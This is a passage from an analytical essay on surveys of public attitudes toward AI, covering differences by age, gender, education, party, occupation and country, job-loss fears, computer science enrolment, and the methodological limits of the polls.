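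Ageing can't explain why the groups moved apart after 2023 either, because the under-30 group contains people of the same ages in every survey. But its members change. By 2026, people who were 27 to 29 in 2023 had left the group, and people aged 18 to 20 had joined and made up about a quarter of it. If the other three-quarters had kept their 2023 views, with 42% more concerned than excited, then 94% of the newcomers would have had to be more concerned than excited to lift the group to 55%. That is very unlikely, which means many young adults must have changed their minds.

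The same goes for people aged 50 to 64. About a fifth of them were 47 to 49 in 2023, when they belonged to a less concerned age group. If nobody had changed their mind, their arrival would have lowered the figure for 50- to 64-year-olds from 59% to about 57%, but it fell to 47%.

Something since 2023 has therefore affected younger and older adults differently. Whether this becomes a cohort effect depends on what today's young adults think at 40. The smaller changes in the table could be due to chance, but these two are too large for that. If Pew had 500 respondents under 30, the margin of error for that group would be about 4.4 points before weighting.

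### What has changed among young adults

Gallup found a similar change using a different question and panel. The share of adults aged 18 to 29 who thought AI did more harm than good was 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. No other age group's share rose as much from 2025 to 2026. Over the same year, the share of young adults with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

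Young adults have also become more pessimistic about jobs. In Gallup's polls, the share who expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year, while the share who expected more jobs fell from 14% to 5%. McClain and Park report that the share who expected fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73% over two years. Young adults had by then caught up with people aged 30 to 64, of whom 72% to 74% expected fewer jobs in 2026. The over-65s were the least pessimistic about jobs, at 63%, although they were the most likely to be more concerned than excited about AI. Most of them no longer depend on a job, and some may be thinking of other harms, such as fraud.

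Young adults are now the group most negative about AI's effect on society, according to Pew Research Center's *Younger adults are more wary of AI's potential impact on society* (2026). ThePrint, an Indian news site, reports that 48% of adults under 30 expected a negative impact over 20 years and 14% a positive one. Pew's figures for all adults were 40% negative and 16% positive.

Teenagers are more hopeful than young adults. eWeek's *Over Half of US Teens Use AI for Schoolwork, Pew Data Shows* reports that 31% of them expected AI to have a positive impact on society and 26% a negative one, while 36% expected a positive impact on their own lives and 15% a negative one. Perhaps people become pessimistic when they start looking for work. But Pew published the teenagers' answers in February 2026, and teenagers may have grown gloomier since then, as young adults did over the past year.

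Gallup has also surveyed Generation Z (people born roughly between 1997 and 2012) with the Walton Family Foundation and GSV Ventures. That research likewise found that Gen Z adults had become more negative about AI even though they use it. GSV Ventures invests in education technology, so it would have had little reason to want this result.

Young adults' use of AI makes the change harder to explain. In the Annenberg surveys, heavy users were much less likely than non-users to expect AI to harm the country. If young adults use AI more than older adults and are still at least as negative, they would probably look even more negative when compared with older adults who use AI equally often.

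In most of the 25 countries that Pew Research Center surveyed in 2025, adults aged 50 and over were more likely than those under 35 to be more concerned than excited about AI. In Greece, 59% of the older group and 18% of the younger group felt this way. Many older people did not answer the question, so the real gaps may be somewhat different.

Jobs are an exception in some places. People aged 18 to 34 were the age group most concerned about AI job losses in several countries, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026), a news report on Pew's 2026 survey of 37 countries. A young Greek, for example, can be enthusiastic about AI in daily life and still expect it to make a first job harder to find.

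### Computing students and the fall in enrolment

Computing students are probably among the young people with the most reason to worry about AI, since it writes code well. Farooqi, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 28 students at the University of Toronto and interviewed 25 of them for about 15 minutes each. The students rated eight statements on a scale from 1 to 7.

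| Statement (shortened) | Average rating |
|---|---|
| I have learned new skills within my field, or wanted to, because of AI | 4.82 |
| I am stressed or anxious about my career prospects because of AI | 4.54 |
| AI could replace or displace my future career roles | 4.54 |
| AI has discouraged me from entering certain roles or industries | 4.29 |
| I have learned skills outside my field, or wanted to, because of AI | 3.61 |
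| I have chosen courses I would not normally have considered because of AI | 3.61 |
| I have left a field of study, or considered it, because of AI | 3.21 |
| I have decided against courses I wanted to take because of AI | 2.61 |

Few of the 28 students were slightly anxious, even though the average answer to the statement about stress was 4.54. Eleven chose 5 or higher, 12 chose exactly 4 and five chose something lower. To produce that average, the 11 must have averaged at least 5.8. So a substantial minority were clearly anxious, and the rest were mostly neutral.

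In the interviews, students worried mainly that AI was replacing the junior developer jobs that graduates used to start in. Two undergraduates were anxious about entering the job market without an internship, while a graduate student who already had an AI-related job felt more confident. Students considered software engineering and web development vulnerable and thought quantum computing and AI research safer, though one worried that AI would become overcrowded too. The seven international students among the 25 faced extra pressure because they needed a job to stay in Canada.

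The researchers recruited with flyers in one university building and through participants' contacts, and anxious students may have been more likely to volunteer for a study of job anxiety. But the study may miss some of the most worried people, since students who had already left computing because of AI could not take part. It shows what anxious computing students worry about, but its sample of 28 is too small to show how common the anxiety is.

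Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026) reports that undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026. The figures come from the National Student Clearinghouse, a non-profit that collects US enrolment records. Undergraduate enrolment in the subject fell by 18% over two years, which implies a fall of about 7% in the first year. Graduate enrolment fell by 27% over the same two years. Total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly in 2026, so a shortage of students can't be the reason.

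The article's title attributes this to AI, and the timing fits, because young adults' concern about AI also rose sharply in 2025 and 2026. But applicants may have been reacting to graduates' trouble finding jobs, and AI is only one possible reason for that trouble. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) mentions reporting that remote work and employers' reluctance to train inexperienced staff may be contributing to weak hiring of young office workers.

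The fall may also have causes unrelated to jobs. Many graduate computing students in the US come from abroad, so visa difficulties could reduce their numbers whatever they think of AI. Some students may have moved to subjects such as data science, which official statistics can count separately. Computing had also grown very fast until recently, so part of the fall may be a return to normal.

Students might leave computing because of AI without fearing it, for example if they think they can now build software without a degree. To separate these reasons, a pollster could ask students who had seriously considered computing why they chose something else, and ask about AI only after they had answered in their own words. Comparing subjects would also help. If fear of AI is the main reason, enrolment should be falling in other subjects exposed to AI, such as translation.

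### Gender, education, income, race and party

Women tend to be more negative about AI than men. In the 2024 Pew survey that McClain and colleagues analysed, 22% of American men and 12% of women expected AI to have a positive impact on the country over the next 20 years. Among the AI experts in the same study, 63% of men and 36% of women expected this.

The gap between men and women was wider among AI experts than in the general public, so knowing less about AI probably doesn't fully explain why women in the general public were more negative about it. But the gap among experts may have other causes, because the women may work in different parts of the field from the men, such as research on AI's harms.

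Differences in AI use could still explain part of the gap in the general public. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025), a report on Pew's 25-country survey, says that women, older people and people with less education are more concerned about AI, while men, highly educated people and heavy internet users are more positive. These groups overlap, so it is hard to tell which characteristic matters.

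Men and women can differ in their concern about AI simply because they use it at different rates. For example, if 60% of men and 40% of women used AI, and 30% of users and 60% of non-users of either gender were mainly concerned, then 42% of men and 48% of women would be mainly concerned. To find out whether differences in use or knowledge of AI explain a real gap, researchers have to compare men and women with similar use and knowledge, usually with a regression. The published breakdowns mostly compare one characteristic at a time. A gap that disappears in such a regression may still be important, because people who dislike AI also tend to avoid using it.

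The effects of education and income vary by attitude and country. The Next Web (2026), a technology news site, reports a European Commission survey of 18 member states in which young people, people on low incomes and people with less education were the most afraid that AI would displace jobs. But in many of the middle-income countries in Pew's 2026 survey, according to TechSpot, wealthier and better-educated people were more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Much of that difference arose because poorer and less-educated people more often said they were not sure.

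These findings are compatible. A university lecturer may confidently predict that the country will have fewer jobs but feel safe in her own. A cleaner with no view on national employment may still be afraid of losing her job because she would miss next month's rent.

Differences by race are harder to measure because most of the groups are small. A group that makes up an eighth of Pew's 3,488 respondents has about 436 members, so its margin of error is about 4.7 points before weighting. Two such groups would have to differ by nearly seven points before chance was an unlikely explanation. Opt-in polls are worse for this because Mercer found that people who gave bogus answers were especially likely to say they were Hispanic.

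Party makes little difference to general concern about AI in the US. In 2025, Pew found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. Trust in business divides the parties more. Gallup found that Republicans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly more than other political groups did, but the share of Republicans with at least some trust fell from 41% in 2025 to 35% in 2026, the largest drop of any political group. If about 1,000 Republicans answered each time, chance alone would rarely produce a drop of more than about four points, so the fall is probably real. Views on regulation may divide the parties differently, and people who distrust companies may also distrust the government's plans to regulate them.

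### Who is exposed and who worries

Occupations that consist largely of writing, coding or analysis score highest on measures of exposure to generative AI, such as the index by Eloundou and colleagues. Makridis found in the Gallup panel study that American workers in more exposed occupations are more likely to fear losing their jobs.

The match is loose, however, partly because the index gives everyone in an occupation the same score. A translator of washing-machine manuals gets the same score as a translator of poetry, though cheap machine translation threatens the first much more. Makridis also notes that two workers with similar exposure may report different levels of concern, and attributes much of that difference to managers. Savings, age and local job prospects could matter just as much.

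Comparing workers by education is another rough test, because graduates more often have jobs exposed to AI. In Gallup's August 2026 telephone poll, graduates were four points more likely than other workers to worry that technology would make their jobs obsolete. That gap could easily be due to chance, because the poll included so few workers that only a gap of about eight points would be statistically significant. The large rise in graduates' worry since 2021 is firmer evidence.

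Lower-income and less-educated people were the most fearful in the European Commission's survey, which seems to contradict the exposure scores. This may be because people's fear depends on how much losing their job would hurt them as well as on how likely the loss is. A warehouse worker with no savings and a 5% risk of losing their job may reasonably be more frightened than an accountant with a paid-off house and a 15% risk. Less-educated workers may also be thinking of robots, which scores for exposure to generative AI leave out.

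### Two surveys of 37 countries

In September 2026, Pew and Gallup each published a survey of 37 countries, less than a week apart, with titles that seemed to contradict each other. Pew's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that people were pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs and economic inequality. Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighed concern, though worry was high in Western countries.

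TechSpot reports that in 34 of the 37 countries Pew surveyed, more people expected AI to lead to fewer jobs than to more jobs. Across the countries, the median share expecting fewer jobs over 20 years was 46%, compared with 13% for little difference, 9% for more jobs and 25% for "not sure". South Korea and Australia had the highest share expecting fewer jobs, at 76%, followed by the US at 71%. In Nigeria, 26% expected fewer jobs and 27% expected more, a gap too small to show which view was more common. In Thailand and the Philippines, more people chose "not sure".

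A good part of the gap between the US and the rest of the world seems to come from people who were not sure. Among Americans who gave a view, 83% expected fewer jobs. The same calculation with the medians gives about 68%, so the gap shrinks from 25 points to about 15. This is a rough estimate because each median may come from a different country.

In 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). By contrast, Israel was the only country in Pew's survey where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned. Across Pew's countries, a median of 37% were more concerned than excited, and 41% were equally concerned and excited.

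Differences in the questions probably explain most of this, since people can be concerned about AI and still view it favourably overall. Gallup also asked some questions only of adults who were aware of AI. In a country where many people have never heard of it, those who have are likely to be younger, richer and more urban than the rest.

Gallup found 25 countries where most adults aware of AI expected it to improve their daily lives, but only 18 where most expected it to benefit their country. Americans are similarly more positive about AI's effect on themselves than on everyone else.

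Rankings of "AI anxiety" need to specify which attitude they measure, as South Korea's results show. In Pew's 2025 survey, according to Axios, only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited, the lowest share of any country surveyed. India had 19%, and the US and Italy had the highest share, at about 50%. A year later, South Korea tied for first in expecting AI to reduce jobs. Opinion may have changed in between, or South Koreans may expect AI to replace workers and still welcome it, perhaps because their country's working-age population is shrinking.

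### Why countries differ

Income is the most obvious explanation for the differences between countries. Pew found that concern was especially widespread in high-income countries and that people in poorer countries were much less likely to expect job losses. Richer countries have more of the office work that language models do well. People there may also have heard more about AI, and TechSpot reports that people with high awareness of it were more concerned about its impact on jobs. But South Korea's low general concern and Israel's excitement show that wealth doesn't always make a public gloomy about AI as a whole.

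Economic growth may matter more than the level of income. In a country where wages have risen for 20 years, people may expect new technology to make them richer. GZERO Media (2026) describes another survey in which Nigeria had the highest net share of people who expected AI to have a positive impact on society, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. It links this optimism to hopes that AI will bring growth and opportunity. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* also connects excitement about AI with economic outlook. It covers the 2025 edition of the AI Monitor, an annual 30-country survey. On average, 52% of people said AI products excited them and 53% said AI made them nervous.

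The link between economic outlook and excitement about AI is less informative if the outlook is about AI itself. People who think AI will help their economy already view it favourably, so they are likely to be more excited about it. Independently measured growth rates would be a better test.

A third possibility is trust in government. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data on AI, finds that people in Southeast Asian countries are consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it. North Americans and Europeans expect less of AI and are more sceptical. People who think AI is competently regulated have less reason to worry about it. But people who like a technology may also be more relaxed about who regulates it, and people who trust their government may be more content in general, including with AI.

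Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports results from the 2026 AI Monitor, which covered 32 countries. People in four English-speaking countries, the US, Canada, Australia and Great Britain, were more nervous and less excited about AI than most. Americans were the most likely to think AI would make their country's economy worse. A majority of Americans called AI's current effect on society mixed, while 35% called it negative and 10% positive.

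Shared media could explain this, because news and online arguments about AI spread easily between English-speaking countries. But these countries are also all rich, and Australians and Britons have much else in common, including similar kinds of office work. Comparing French-speaking and English-speaking Canadians would be a more convincing test, because they have the same national government and a similar economy but different media.

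Translation can make countries look different when their opinions are the same. English speakers use "concerned" for anything from mild unease to alarm, and a translator has to pick a word that may be stronger or weaker. If the Korean word sounds more serious, fewer Koreans will choose it. "Fewer jobs" is much easier to translate, which is one reason to trust comparisons between countries more on jobs than on feelings. Comparing one country's answers over time avoids the problem as long as the wording stays the same. Pew had previously asked the jobs question only in the US, so the 2026 figures are the first for every other country.

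Interview methods also differ between countries. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew Research Center surveyed Americans through its online panel and people in most other countries by phone or face to face. People may be more polite about technology, or more reluctant to admit having no opinion, when they talk to an interviewer in person than when they answer alone online.

Ipsos recruits online in most of the countries it surveys. In poorer countries, people with internet access tend to be more urban, wealthier and better educated, and Ipsos warns that its samples there do not represent the whole population. If 40% of a country's adults were online and 70% of them were excited about AI, compared with 40% of everyone else, an online poll would find 70% excitement, while the true national figure would be 52%. Weighting the online sample by age and sex would not fix this if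 villagers without internet access had different views on AI from city dwellers of the same age and sex.

Such samples probably make the Ipsos results overstate enthusiasm in poorer countries. They can't explain the whole difference between rich and poor countries, though, because Pew found a similar pattern using interviewers who reached people without internet access.
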